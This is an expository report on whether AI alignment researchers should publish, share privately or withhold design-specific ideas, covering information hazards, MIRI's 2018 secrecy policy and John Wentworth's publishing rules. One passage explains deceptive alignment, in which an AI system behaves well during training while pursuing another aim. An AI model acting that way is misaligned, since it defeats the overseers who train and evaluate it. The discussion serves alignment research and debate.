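# Whether to publish AI alignment ideas that depend on a particular AGI design

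## What the dilemma is and why it is hardest for design-specific plans

AI alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Some alignment proposals apply to almost any AI system, but others make sense only if advanced AI takes one particular form. To explain a proposal of the second kind, a researcher has to explain how a system of that form might work, which could help someone else build it. Since at least 2018, researchers have disagreed about whether to publish these proposals, share them with a few trusted colleagues or say nothing.

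### The basic terms

Definitions of alignment vary in scope. Seth Herd, a researcher who previously modelled human thought with neural networks, describes it as the effort to make advanced AI want what humanity wants, which goes beyond obeying one developer. Keivan Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, also requires that a system's objectives and behaviour stay acceptably compatible with human values even when someone is attacking it or conditions differ from those of its training.

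Capabilities research increases what an AI system can do. Navaie distinguishes it from alignment research by what each has to demonstrate. A capabilities researcher shows that a system can do something, while an alignment researcher has to show that it will not do something, however hard anyone tries to make it. This distinction works better for results than for ideas, because a single insight into how a system learns may serve both purposes.

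Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Some writers use a stricter definition. The 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, for example, defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task.

A system's architecture is its overall design, which covers its parts, how they learn and how they work together. An alignment plan is architecture-specific, or design-specific, when it works only if developers build AGI to a particular design. One candidate for AGI is the language model agent, a language model combined with memory, tools and instructions so that it pursues goals over many steps. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A plan to catch misbehaviour by reading that reasoning is design-specific,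 because an overseer can't read the reasoning of a system that doesn't write it down.

### When true information does harm

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm, or enable someone to cause it, if it spreads. Bostrom left out falsehoods, though they also do harm. He did not try to measure how common or serious the harms from true information are, or to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Calling an idea an information hazard in his sense therefore identifies a risk but does not settle whether to publish the idea.

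Several of Bostrom's categories of information hazard apply to AI designs. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent idea that is already public, because an adversary with many options then knows which one to examine first.

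Alignment researchers shortened the term to "infohazard" and applied it to the information itself. In *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) objected that the word had come to cover two different things. He wanted to keep it for information that harms the person who hears it, such as the ending of a novel they are halfway through. The DNA sequence of smallpox doesn't harm a reader's mind, but society is better off if nobody has it. He chose to call that kind of information an "exfohazard", adapting a reader's suggestion of "outfohazard". Another reader defended the older usage because people in biodefence already say "infohazard" in Bostrom's broad sense. Both words are still in use.

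A good idea about how to build AGI would be an exfohazard. Developers who learn it benefit, at least in the short run, so those best able to use it are the least likely to ask others to keep it from them. Any restraint therefore has to come from the person who has the idea.

### What publication risks and what silence costs

The case for silence is that publication may bring AGI sooner and leave less time to make it safe. The harm depends on how much sooner a capability arrives because someone published than it would have if others had found it themselves. The alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses the likely size of this speed-up in his rules for publishing. The worry extends to work that researchers regard purely as safety research. Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk*, a talk on artificial superintelligence, that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress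 toward catastrophic capabilities.

The case for publication is that silence removes criticism, collaborators and any chance that developers will use the idea. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (307th, 2023), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case forcefully ("timelines" are estimates of when AGI will arrive). It argues that people must learn how to build a general intelligence at all in order to work out how to build an aligned one. Promising alignment work will therefore have implications for capabilities, and a researcher who avoids every such implication will avoid the work that might lead somewhere. The post argues strongly that silence does harm, but says little about its benefit, calling the resulting slowdown minor without estimating it.

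Publication may bring little criticism in practice. Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He coded the papers alone and the sample is tiny, so the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. Even so, a researcher who publishes cannot count on a serious check. Withholding the work rules out any check from outside. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, explains that people without the code cannot reproduce a result, and people with only brief, restricted access to a system cannot confirm a claim that it is safe.

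Criticism is valuable even when the critics reject the whole plan. In late 2022, just after OpenAI published its approach to alignment, Rob Bensinger wrote up a challenge on behalf of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but praised OpenAI for publishing it, and they asked Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. They thought that writing a plan forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where its own staff can notice contradictions and outsiders can argue. The one exception they allowed was that an organisation might publish "with sensitive parts fuzzed out" if some of its plan rested on its own model of how AGI works.

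That exception is reasonable for a company whose plan consists mostly of tests, staffing and procedures. But in an architecture-specific plan, everything else depends on the model of how AGI works.

### One invented plan at three levels of detail

In a hypothetical example, a researcher believes that the first AGI will keep learning while it works, through a nightly replay step that reviews selected episodes from the day and rewrites the system's long-term memory. She thinks this step is also where the system's aims could drift from the ones its developers gave it. She has a plan to prevent the drift and can describe it at three levels of detail.

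The least revealing description states only the plan's goal. She writes that a system that learns on the job must keep its original aims, and that she has a way to ensure this. An AGI builder learns nothing from this description, but a critic can't assess the plan beyond agreeing that its goal is good.

She could go further and name the component, writing that drift enters through the replay step and that a check there will stop it. A critic could then ask whether aims might also drift during the day, before any replay, but could not tell whether the check would work. A builder would learn that someone who has thought hard about the problem expects replay to be the part worth investing in. That is an idea hazard if the thought is new to the builder, and an attention hazard if replay was already one of twenty techniques in the literature.

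In the full mechanism, the system uses a formula given by the researcher to calculate a benefit *b* for each episode, which is how much replaying that episode would improve its predictions on later tasks. The check calculates a drift score *d*, which measures how much the replay would change the system's ranking of outcomes in a fixed set of test situations. The system replays an episode only if *b* is high and *d* is below 1.

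A critic can now find a fault that nobody could have found from the aim or the component. The limit applies to each episode separately, so a hundred episodes that each score 0.5 all pass, and if their effects add up in the same direction they move the ranking by 50. The critic can build a small version, confirm the problem and propose a limit on the night's total.

A builder who reads the same page gets the formula for *b*, which may be the missing piece of a system that learns for months without losing what it knew. The formula works without *d*, so the builder can make the system more capable and leave out the check that keeps it safe. The builder may do this without bad intent, simply because the check slows learning.

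An outline description is a public account of a plan that leaves out the mechanism that would make it work. As the example shows, such a description satisfies few people because critics need the same details that builders want. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure to reconcile openness with information hazards and commercial secrets. Such a scheme helps most where an author can separate the evidence for a claim from the mechanism behind it. The researcher in the example could publish her measurements of drift and keep the formula for *b* to herself, but then her readers would have to take the measurements on trust.

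Rules from neighbouring fields also fit badly. Computer security has settled customs for disclosing flaws so that defenders can repair them. *Autonomous Research Agents* recounts a 2020 argument by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe that whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders depends on the structure of each field. They warned against importing computer security's customs wholesale into AI. A recent economic model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), gives a reason to expect that openness could slow a race. If every laboratory in a country published everything immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier, and each would bear the whole of the danger that its own research added, so each would have reason to do less research. But the model leaves out foreign rivals, and private research outside the shared frontier restores the incentive to hurry.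 The model also assumes that capability findings and safety findings are separate and have different effects, while a design-specific alignment idea can be both kinds of finding.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether the design idea is correct is one question. If AGI turns out to have no replay step, the formula gives builders little and the check has nothing to act on. Doubt about the design therefore pulls in both directions, a bind that Steven Byrnes has met in his work on brain-like AGI. Suppose the design is right with probability *p*, and that publication does good *B* and harm *H* only if it is right. The expected value of publishing is then *p*(*B* − *H*), and *p* affects its size but never its sign. A researcher who says "I am probably wrong, so it can do no harm" has also given a reason to think that it can do no good. (A wrong idea can still waste people's time,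 and a partly right one can still improve a product, so the cancellation is only approximate.)

Others may also discover a private idea independently, which researchers call rederivation. If another team would have reached the formula for *b* in four months, publishing it now speeds up its discovery by at most four months. Some people conclude that publishing does little harm. Byrnes drew the opposite conclusion in his reply to 307th. He argued that if an idea is true, and people must discover it on the way to AGI, he can keep quiet until someone else publishes it and only then discuss the safety work that depends on it. Which conclusion is right depends on how much of that safety work needs an early start. If the work takes three years and AGI arrives one year after the discovery, waiting is a mistake.

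Other teams may also rederive only part of the work. A rival team that arrives at *b* was looking for a system that learns better and had no reason to look for *d*, so evidence that others will soon have the design does not show that they will have the safety plan.

Whether a safety plan works also depends on who knows the idea. Private circulation, which means sharing an idea only with chosen readers, might have been enough to expose the fault in the limit on *d*, since one good critic would do. But it would not have put the check into anyone's system, because the developers who build the replay step have to know about the check and believe in it. One commenter on 307th's post doubted that a small group could solve alignment while carefully talking to nobody else, and was certain that such a group could not get the leading companies to adopt the solution.

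Secrecy also works better against some people than others. In the discussion *Publishing alignment research and infohazards*, one participant doubted that researchers could keep their ideas from a determined government's intelligence service, and feared that researchers would end up sharing those ideas with only the most capable and dangerous organisations. An adversary who sees someone trying to conceal an idea may also infer that it is valuable and put more effort into it, as Bostrom noted.

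### What to ask of each case

People who have faced this choice worked on different designs, in different years and with different amounts to lose, so this report compares their cases by asking the same five questions about each.

- What did they withhold: the mechanism, the component, or even the aim?
- From whom did they withhold it? The public, AI companies, other alignment researchers and colleagues in the same building are very different audiences.
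- Why did they do it? Fear of a speed-up is one reason, and doubt about whether the idea is any good can look much the same from outside.
- What did the silence or the publication cost, and who paid?
- What happened to the idea? Others may have rederived it, or events may have shown that it was wrong.

The last of these is the hardest to answer. While an idea stays secret, outsiders cannot compare it with what others later published, and they have only the withholder's word that it was worth keeping secret. If someone withholds an idea and never mentions it, there is no case to examine. The known cases therefore come from people who said they had withheld something, and they may have been less strict about secrecy than those who said nothing.

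## MIRI's decision in 2018 to keep its research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, turned to the alignment problem around 2003 and spent years trying to interest others in it. In November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its new research private. Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explained why in *2018 Update*, a post he wrote with several colleagues.

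The research was an attempt to replace the method by which almost all AI systems now learn. As a safety plan, it depends very heavily on the AGI's design, because it does nothing for an AGI that someone builds with the usual method.

### What MIRI said about the research

Developers ordinarily train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to reduce its errors. This works well, but nobody designs the resulting reasoning, which is hard to inspect. Soares thought that an AGI built this way would be too opaque to align. MIRI wanted an optimisation method as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It did not expect the new method to be faster or more convenient.

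Alongside this work, staff were trying to build parts of a thinking system whose workings a person could follow, without going back to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI. They were also running software experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had previously put into code. The ideas came from Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. One question Soares suggested the work might help answer was whether there is a loophole-free way to cap how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser.

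MIRI published the aim of its plan and named the component that mattered, but did not explain how the method would work. Outsiders therefore could not check whether it worked, though they could still ask why any company would adopt a method that offered no gain in speed.

### What "nondisclosed by default" meant

MIRI would keep most results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because MIRI expected a specific benefit to safety. This reversed the default in most sciences, where researchers publish their results unless they have a reason not to.

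Soares did not name a person or committee to make these decisions. He came closest to describing a procedure in a footnote about closed retreats and research rooms, where everyone understood that ideas would stay private except perhaps after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process", and then only with everyone's active support. He also left open whether any finding MIRI later released would go to the public, to other closed safety groups, or only to groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good.

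MIRI still published some research. *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) lists much of it, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames (a mathematical way of describing agents) and Evan Hubinger's survey of eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI. But MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, so nobody could use it to judge the private research.

### The reasons for secrecy

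Fear of speeding up AI development was one of several reasons for the decision, and Soares was unsure how much weight it deserved. MIRI sought what he called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity in ways that a student today is not. Soares could not predict whether a clearer understanding of alignment would also help people build more powerful AI, and he compared two precedents.

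Soares compared the insights MIRI might produce to interval arithmetic and probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's insights turned out like that, Soares thought it should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, and an engineer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. But the theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. An insight of that sort may take five or ten years to show where it leads, so Soares wanted to delay its release, possibly for a very long time.

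He also argued that MIRI's early results were not much use to anyone else. Machine learning researchers did not use logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. He compared MIRI's notes at the time to the journals of Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations. This argument is in tension with the fear that publishing would speed up capabilities research, since notes too muddled to help a safety researcher are unlikely to help a capabilities researcher either. Both can be right only if the danger is what other people might make of the ideas years later, in which case any good that others might do with them is also years away.

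MIRI also wanted its researchers to feel free to think about ideas that might not be safe to publish. People at MIRI, including Soares, noticed that they shied away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not examined, and they rarely examined those implications because doing so takes a lot of effort. A person who expects to publish everything ends up searching only among ideas that are clearly safe to publish, and Soares suspected that most of the deep ideas lay elsewhere. Under the new policy, researchers could have an idea and discuss it with colleagues before deciding whether to release it.

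The evidence for this came from the researchers themselves, who reported that they thought more freely and took their brainstorming further in the closed rooms and retreats. This is weak support for secrecy in particular. Two years later MIRI observed that small research retreats in general seem to produce unusually good conversations, and attributed much of the effect to their novelty and short duration. The researchers might have done as well at a retreat whose results they planned to publish. The flinching itself is easier to believe, and it is a drawback of openness that would not show up in a list of publications.

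Soares also wanted to save the time spent explaining unfinished work to strangers. On balance, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research considerably. He said MIRI had not adopted it years earlier because of its drawbacks, but these seemed bearable now that MIRI was less short of money and outreach no longer looked like its particular strength.

### Donors who could not see the work

Soares listed those drawbacks himself. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism from outside, other researchers would lose the benefit of its insights, and secrecy would create social and practical burdens. He planned to work on the recruiting problem and was not much worried about the loss to other researchers, who he thought had gained little from MIRI's papers. He wrote that MIRI would probably suffer the remaining drawbacks in full. He conceded that the few outsiders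 working on the same problems would suffer a real loss, and invited them to get in touch or apply for a job.

Larks, a pseudonymous donor who reviews AI safety organisations each year for other donors, soon became a clear example of the fundraising problem. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, which covers research from 2017, Larks had already complained that MIRI was posting results on a specialist forum without writing them up as papers, and feared that its work would become "increasingly illegible from the outside". Larks also noted that Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, had granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because a published result, logical induction, had impressed one of the foundation's reviewers.

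In December 2018 Larks found that MIRI had published almost nothing that year, and was unsure how to respond. Charlatans can take advantage of donors who fund people claiming that their work is important and must be secret, but refusing to fund secret work encourages researchers to reveal dangerous ideas. An organisation may also be silent because it has nothing to publish, or because its staff enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets. Larks considered a few remedies, such as letting major donors read the private work and vouch for it to others, but saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this. MIRI's staff were generous with their time in trying to explain their work. Larks had given to MIRI for many years and still thought highly of its earlier research, but gave it nothing that year, citing the lack of disclosure and MIRI's large budget and reserves.

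MIRI did not run short of money. It spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and more than $7.4 million in 2020, when Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million. So keeping its research private mostly hurt small donors, who could not tell whether their gifts did any good, and anyone who relied on reviewers like Larks to compare organisations.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Some of MIRI's secrecy applied among its own researchers. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, recalled in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that managers told her and other researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because a colleague with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to describe their projects to an executive, who would put people with similar work in touch.

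One reader of her account thought this made no sense. It might be reasonable to keep a clever idea about AGI off the internet, but MIRI's own researchers presumably understood the danger as well as anyone. Another reader found the rules reasonable for any organisation with real secrets to keep. The best argument in the exchange was that the rule hid who was working on something secret, and nobody could reconstruct an AI technique from knowing that. MIRI could have protected the same ideas by letting people say only "I am on a secret project", which would have left everyone else free to talk.

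Taylor left after MIRI had begun the private research but before the 2018 announcement, so her account does not establish how colleagues treated each other after the announcement. Others disputed parts of her account. In her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, she answers the most popular criticism, which concerned the causes of her mental health problems, not the rule on asking questions.

If her memory is right, the rule worked against one of the main benefits Soares later claimed for secrecy, that researchers could share ideas with each other before worrying about the outside world. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a forum post by an outside critic, endorses gathering the best researchers in one organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside", so that they can collaborate without spreading dangerous ideas. The critic thought MIRI had not lived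 up to this. Conjecture, a company that adopted its own secrecy policy in 2022, put formal information barriers between its projects.

### What came of the project

In 2018, nobody at MIRI who worked on the new research directions expected them to fail soon. At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported that the work had made less concrete progress than expected and that MIRI was scaling it back.

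In the full 2020 update, Soares wrote more bluntly that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Part of the reason was that progress was too slow, and they thought AGI might arrive before the work could help. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments. Soares still had some hope for the underlying theory. MIRI kept the technical details private, along with most of its other research.

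The announcement was hard for outsiders to interpret. One reader took it to mean that MIRI was abandoning the kind of theory it had published before 2017. MIRI had to explain that this work was continuing and only the newer, private directions were shrinking.

Soares did not know why the project had failed. He suggested that MIRI might have carried it out badly, that the problem might be too hard, or that the theory might be wrong. Outside critics could have helped distinguish between these explanations, but MIRI had not published the theory. The failure doesn't show that secrecy was the cause, because most ambitious research fails even when it is published, and no comparable group was working on the same ideas openly. But Soares had predicted that the policy would greatly speed up research, and progress was still too slow to satisfy him.

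The admission is some evidence against the suspicion that MIRI was using secrecy to hide a lack of results, since MIRI volunteered the bad news to its own donors. It doesn't show whether the secrecy was useful, because a method can fail as a route to safe AGI and still contain a trick that would help somebody build an unsafe one. Outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's private notes contain such a trick, or whether anyone has rederived the ideas. No rival foundation has replaced gradient descent for training the leading AI systems, but that would also be true if MIRI had published everything and nobody had used it.

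MIRI has since lost confidence in the wider field as well. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

### Should researchers hide a partial solution?

MIRI's 2018 reasons for keeping its research private concern ideas that might help people build more powerful AI. Those reasons don't cover alignment ideas that add nothing to capabilities, and MIRI would have had to decide whether to publish such ideas if the project had partly succeeded. In a forum discussion about publishing, one participant argued that a researcher may have good reason to hide them.

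Publishing an alignment idea can do harm even if the idea does nothing to advance capabilities. For example, a method might solve outer alignment, the problem of giving a system the right objective in training, but not address deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Several rich companies might read about the method and wrongly conclude that the whole alignment problem is solved. If they reached dangerous capabilities before anyone finished the remaining work or persuaded them that they were wrong, publication would have made things worse. People who decide what to publish by weighing how much an idea helps alignment against how much it helps capabilities would overlook this harm.

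Another participant raised three objections. The researcher can publish the flaws along with the method. Companies will probably build powerful AI whether or not they have a solution, so publishing a flawed one changes little. And a researcher who hides every partial result is relying entirely on finishing the work alone, without collaborators or critics, when no safety organisation was able to finish the work that way. The participant allowed that secrecy might make sense near the end, once a single group could reach a complete solution.

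The first objection is weaker than it looks, because a warning about deceptive alignment does not help readers who think deceptive alignment is imaginary, and they are the ones likely to misuse the method. The second objection is stronger. The argument for secrecy depends on there being developers who would have waited for a solution but stop waiting because of a bad one. If few developers would have waited, secrecy prevents little harm, while the loss of criticism is certain.

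The first participant mostly conceded this point, with one possible exception. A company might accept that it will eventually need a robust solution but believe that its current system isn't dangerous yet, and a plausible partial method could make that belief easier to hold. Even then, the participant could not imagine keeping real progress from everyone, and suggested sharing it first with perhaps five or twenty people.

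## John Wentworth's rules for publishing alignment work

In July 2022, alignment researcher John Wentworth posted on LessWrong the rules of thumb he uses to decide how private to keep his work. He concluded that most theorists can write freely in public because hardly anyone will read their work. This is nearly the opposite of MIRI's default, which was to keep results private unless someone decided to release them.

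Wentworth started from a position close to MIRI's. He thought the hard and useful parts of alignment research are mostly about understanding agency and intelligence, and that this understanding naturally also helps people build more capable AI. He studies abstraction, roughly how a short summary of a complicated system can keep what matters about it, which might well be useful to someone building AGI. He had seen no adequate discussion of what to publish and did not much trust his own judgement on security, so he asked readers to argue with him. Several did, and one of them changed Wentworth's mind on an important point.

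### The "Nobody Cares" model

Wentworth calls his default the "Nobody Cares" model. He puts the median number of citations for a piece of research at about zero, excluding self-citations, and the median number of people who make any effort to use it at zero. He thinks most people who cite a paper haven't read all of it. An idea keeps spreading only if each person who picks it up passes it on to more than one other person on average, and most ideas spread less than that. If each reader passes an idea on to half a person on average, 20 initial readers lead to about 20 more before the idea stops spreading.

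AI companies have a reason to ignore alignment theory. Most theoretical ideas achieve little in practice, including most that sound good to intelligent people. An idea that does work usually takes months of effort and often needs further insights or supporting techniques that don't exist yet. Engineers know this, so they wait for an impressive demonstration before they pay attention. Machine learning has unusually many clever ideas that fail, so Wentworth thinks its practitioners are right to be especially dismissive.

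The gap between theory and practice therefore slows down anyone who tries to use an idea and discourages most people from trying. Wentworth would rely on this gap if the researcher publishes no flashy demonstrations, has little name recognition outside alignment, and is not working on something that would directly or immediately advance capabilities by a lot.

The first two conditions also restrict what the researcher can do later. Suppose a theorist publishes freely for three years and then builds a striking demonstration to attract funding. Her new readers will read her old posts with far more interest than anyone had when she wrote them. Wentworth concluded that a researcher who relies on obscurity has to stay obscure, at least until the earlier work looks harmless, or else keep the more interesting later work secret. He expects most early theory to turn out harmless, so this commitment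 mainly restricts researchers whose early work proves important, who are unfortunately the ones whose later work other researchers would most want to see.

Design-specific plans often fail the third condition. In the invented replay plan, for example, an engineer could code the formula for choosing useful memories directly, so the gap between theory and practice is too small to offer much protection.

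### When obscurity is not enough

Wentworth has a stricter rule, "Keep It To Yourself", for research that would directly help capabilities. Even an obscure post reaches a few people, and one of them may notice the capability gain and build a demonstration that attracts everyone else. He would not publish such research and, depending on how direct the gain looked, might not tell anybody about it. But he would not go to great lengths to protect it. He does not think it matters much at this level if government surveillance picks up his Google Docs, since a spy agency would presumably not publish what it stole.

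Wentworth asks for extreme caution only when an adversary is plausibly likely to pay attention and the research offers a very large capability gain immediately, with no significant gap between theory and practice. An agency that steals a vague theory still has most of the work to do. In 2022, he doubted that any spy agency had a world-class machine learning laboratory, and he assumed that spying was too expensive to waste on random theorists. He hoped few researchers would ever need this much secrecy, and he declined to give advice on achieving it because he did not think he was good at it.

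Wentworth thinks most secrecy should be temporary. A researcher can hold an idea back long enough to test it on a limited use, and will usually find that it has little effect on capabilities. One commenter raised the harder case of a researcher whose method lets an image classifier detect when a picture is unlike anything in its training data. The commenter asked whether the researcher should run a large, impressive test to learn whether the method scales, and then tell no one. Wentworth's advice supports running the test in private, but it is less helpful if the test succeeds, because the researcher then has both a useful safety tool and the kind of demonstration that draws attention.

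Wentworth did not assume that it is safe to share ideas with other alignment researchers. He thought they were no better than outsiders at telling a safe program from a dangerous one, and that few of them, himself included, were careful about what code they ran. He trusted them more to keep an idea private, because anyone who leaked it would lose their reputation. Wentworth gave feedback on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), which the company published two days after his post.

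When several people have the same idea, the one who thinks it least dangerous, or who minds danger least, decides whether it becomes public. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse. If five people hold a dangerous idea and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is about 67%. Wentworth gave this little weight because an idea that many people already have is unlikely to stay secret for long anyway. That is true, but a delay of, say, two years may still be worth something, and the most careless of the five can prevent it.

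He was also relaxed about repeating ideas already public. If an idea has been available for a while without catching on, that is good evidence that it doesn't spread easily, and one more mention will make little difference. He made an exception for people with a very large following. Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard suggests another exception, for a respected specialist with few followers who tells the right reader which of many neglected ideas deserves a second look.

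### Pioneers who know what to look for

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AGI safe, objected that Wentworth was worrying about the wrong readers. Byrnes was concerned about a few pioneers who are trying to develop the next big idea in AI long before it arrives. These people are insightful, recognise important insights, and search in places that others ignore. He was not very concerned about the huge number of machine learning practitioners who follow whatever is popular or immediately useful.

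He compared AI to a contest to build the fastest vehicle. The newspapers follow two companies building better trains, while someone else is trying to build the first rocket and is stuck because they need heat-resistant tiles. That person ignores the train news and is working through the obscure literature on tiles. A paper on tiles is just as useful to them if nobody else has cited it.

Byrnes's ideal solution was to work out the whole path to AGI, tell nobody, and avoid publishing anything on that path, whether or not it would be useful today. He admitted that the first step is hard. The rule would also prevent publication of the important parts of any architecture-specific plan, since they all lie on the path its author expects AGI to take. In practice, Byrnes publishes the safety problem and withholds part of the design.

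Wentworth considered what might protect his own work from such a reader and found each protection inadequate. Very few people do technical work on abstraction, so a pioneer who searched for it could easily find his. Pioneers who read alignment research are more likely to find his work, and may come to care about alignment through that reading, but people who don't care might find it too. A pioneer could also recognise a useful theory without a demonstration, after a few days of attention. He accepted that obscurity is a weaker defence against pioneers than against most people, and that he needed to rethink other conclusions that depended on obscurity.

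He still hoped that anyone who dug that deep would also come across a lot of writing about alignment. Byrnes gave this some weight but offered himself as a counterexample. He reads the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins, takes what is useful and ignores what they say about alignment, which he considers foolish. Someone could likewise use Byrnes's ideas and ignore what he says about alignment.

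Byrnes's objection is persuasive because Wentworth's evidence is about typical readers. Even if the median number of users is zero, an idea could still have one user, and one is enough if that person is building the first AGI. The objection matters less if large companies reach AGI by expanding methods they already use, since a lone pioneer with an obscure theory may then make little difference. But Wentworth, like Byrnes, expected that pioneers were the most likely people to build AGI, so he could not dismiss the objection on those grounds.

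### How unread work could help alignment

Another alignment theorist found the "Nobody Cares" model self-defeating, because it is hard to see how work that nobody cares about will help. The theorist did not expect to build aligned AGI alone, so somebody else would have to find the work and use it. Other researchers would also have to build on it, which means recruiting them, largely from computer science. Many talented people, including the theorist, want recognition, and a field that tries to stay obscure can't offer much of it.

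Wentworth replied that people who know what to look for can find work that has not spread widely. Someone who thinks through how alignment plans fail will arrive at certain questions, such as how to locate a human concept inside an AI's own model of the world, or how to keep a system's values from drifting. Engineers who are just trying to build AGI are much less likely to ask them. He conceded that some steps need a fairly large community. For example, it may take many people to link human concepts to the places where a trained network represents them. But those people need the tools for looking inside networks, which can become widely known without the theory behind them spreading.

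This reply works best for questions that only alignment researchers ask. It works badly for abstraction, which Wentworth had agreed a pioneer might search for, because the same knowledge leads both the alignment researcher and the pioneer to the same post. Obscurity only filters out people who aren't interested in the question, so it can't stop interested people with dangerous intentions.

The theorist was not satisfied either. Some groups might build unaligned AGI if alignment research were obscure, but would use the research if it were famous. More people might take the danger seriously if alignment were a well-known and respectable subject. The theorist thought their own research programme needed closer to 10 people than 1,000, but fame would help attract the best 10. A later stage might also require neuroscientists, experimentalists or hardware engineers who had never heard of the theory.

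The theorist accepted that publishing might bring AGI sooner. They thought AGI was more likely to go well if it came from theoretical insight than from trial and error, even if the theoretical route was faster, and especially if the same insights helped with alignment. Under Wentworth's rules, the danger of publishing depends mainly on how much it advances capabilities. On the theorist's view, it also matters which kind of AGI publishing makes likely, and a researcher might reasonably accept AGI arriving sooner if people would understand its design.

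Another commenter had once considered keeping everything secret but mostly decided against it. They pointed out that researchers can't control whether their work stays obscure. Other people build on a theory, and the spirit of an idea can spread even when nobody remembers where it came from. If the alignment field grows quickly, a later researcher may produce the famous demonstration using ideas that the original author was careful never to promote. The commenter thought early alignment researchers were in real danger of contributing to disaster this way. But they concluded that most should still work in the open, because private work hampers collaboration, puts off recruits and leaves researchers with nothing to show funders.

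The same commenter passed on a story about researchers who stopped publishing. American and British physicists voluntarily stopped publishing on atomic energy in 1940. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on this very active subject had stopped appearing, and he cited their absence when he wrote to Stalin to urge an atomic bomb project. Wentworth's rules could produce a similar signal, since a theorist who follows them publishes steadily and then stops when the work becomes important. The half-serious remedy that came with the story was to keep publishing under the same names but make the papers useless. An alignment researcher who did that would waste the time of colleagues whose help they needed.

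### Publishing 95% of an idea

Another objection to the "Nobody Cares" model is that published work accumulates over years. About 95% of the time, a researcher who follows the model finds that a piece of work looks unimportant and publishes it. Eventually the researcher combines the published work with a new insight and sees a clear capability gain. They keep that insight secret, but 95% of what anyone needs is already public, and someone else may supply the remaining 5% without realising what it does.

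The commenter who raised this thought the timing would be especially bad. If the work was any good, alignment researchers would soon want to influence industry and government, and many outsiders would be reading everything they had written. Both of Wentworth's conditions for extreme caution would then hold, though neither did when the researcher was publishing, so the rules might work for years but fail when they mattered most.

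Wentworth disagreed about the size of the danger. He estimated that publishing 95% of the insights behind a result would cut maybe 10% from the average time before anyone outside his circle implemented it. Publishing all of the insights without a flashy demonstration would cut maybe 20%. He compared this to an unfinished software library that nobody uses. A programmer who wants the same functions will probably start from scratch, and few people will find even a finished library if nobody shows it off.

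If others would have needed 60 months, publishing 95% of the insights brings the result 6 months closer, to month 54. Publishing everything without a demonstration brings it 12 months closer, to month 48. On these figures, the last 5% of the insights accounts for half of the speed-up, so withholding it is worthwhile but prevents only half of the harm. Because the estimates are percentages, the speed-up in months grows with the researcher's lead. If others would have needed 120 months, the speed-ups double to 12 and 24 months.

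An average can also hide the case that Byrnes worried about. Suppose that after full publication there is a three-in-four chance that nobody uses the idea and others still take 60 months, and a one-in-four chance that a pioneer finds it and finishes in 12. The average is 48 months, the 20% reduction that Wentworth estimated, but the result arrives either on schedule or four years early, never 12 months early. Someone who fears that AGI will come before anyone can make it safe should care mostly about the chance that it arrives four years early.

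However, getting one result sooner does not necessarily bring AGI sooner. If AGI also needs another component that will take 60 months whatever anyone publishes, having this one at month 48 changes little. Wentworth based his percentages on intuition rather than past cases. Safety research that later improved AI systems, such as research on induction heads and learning from human feedback, gives a better test of them.

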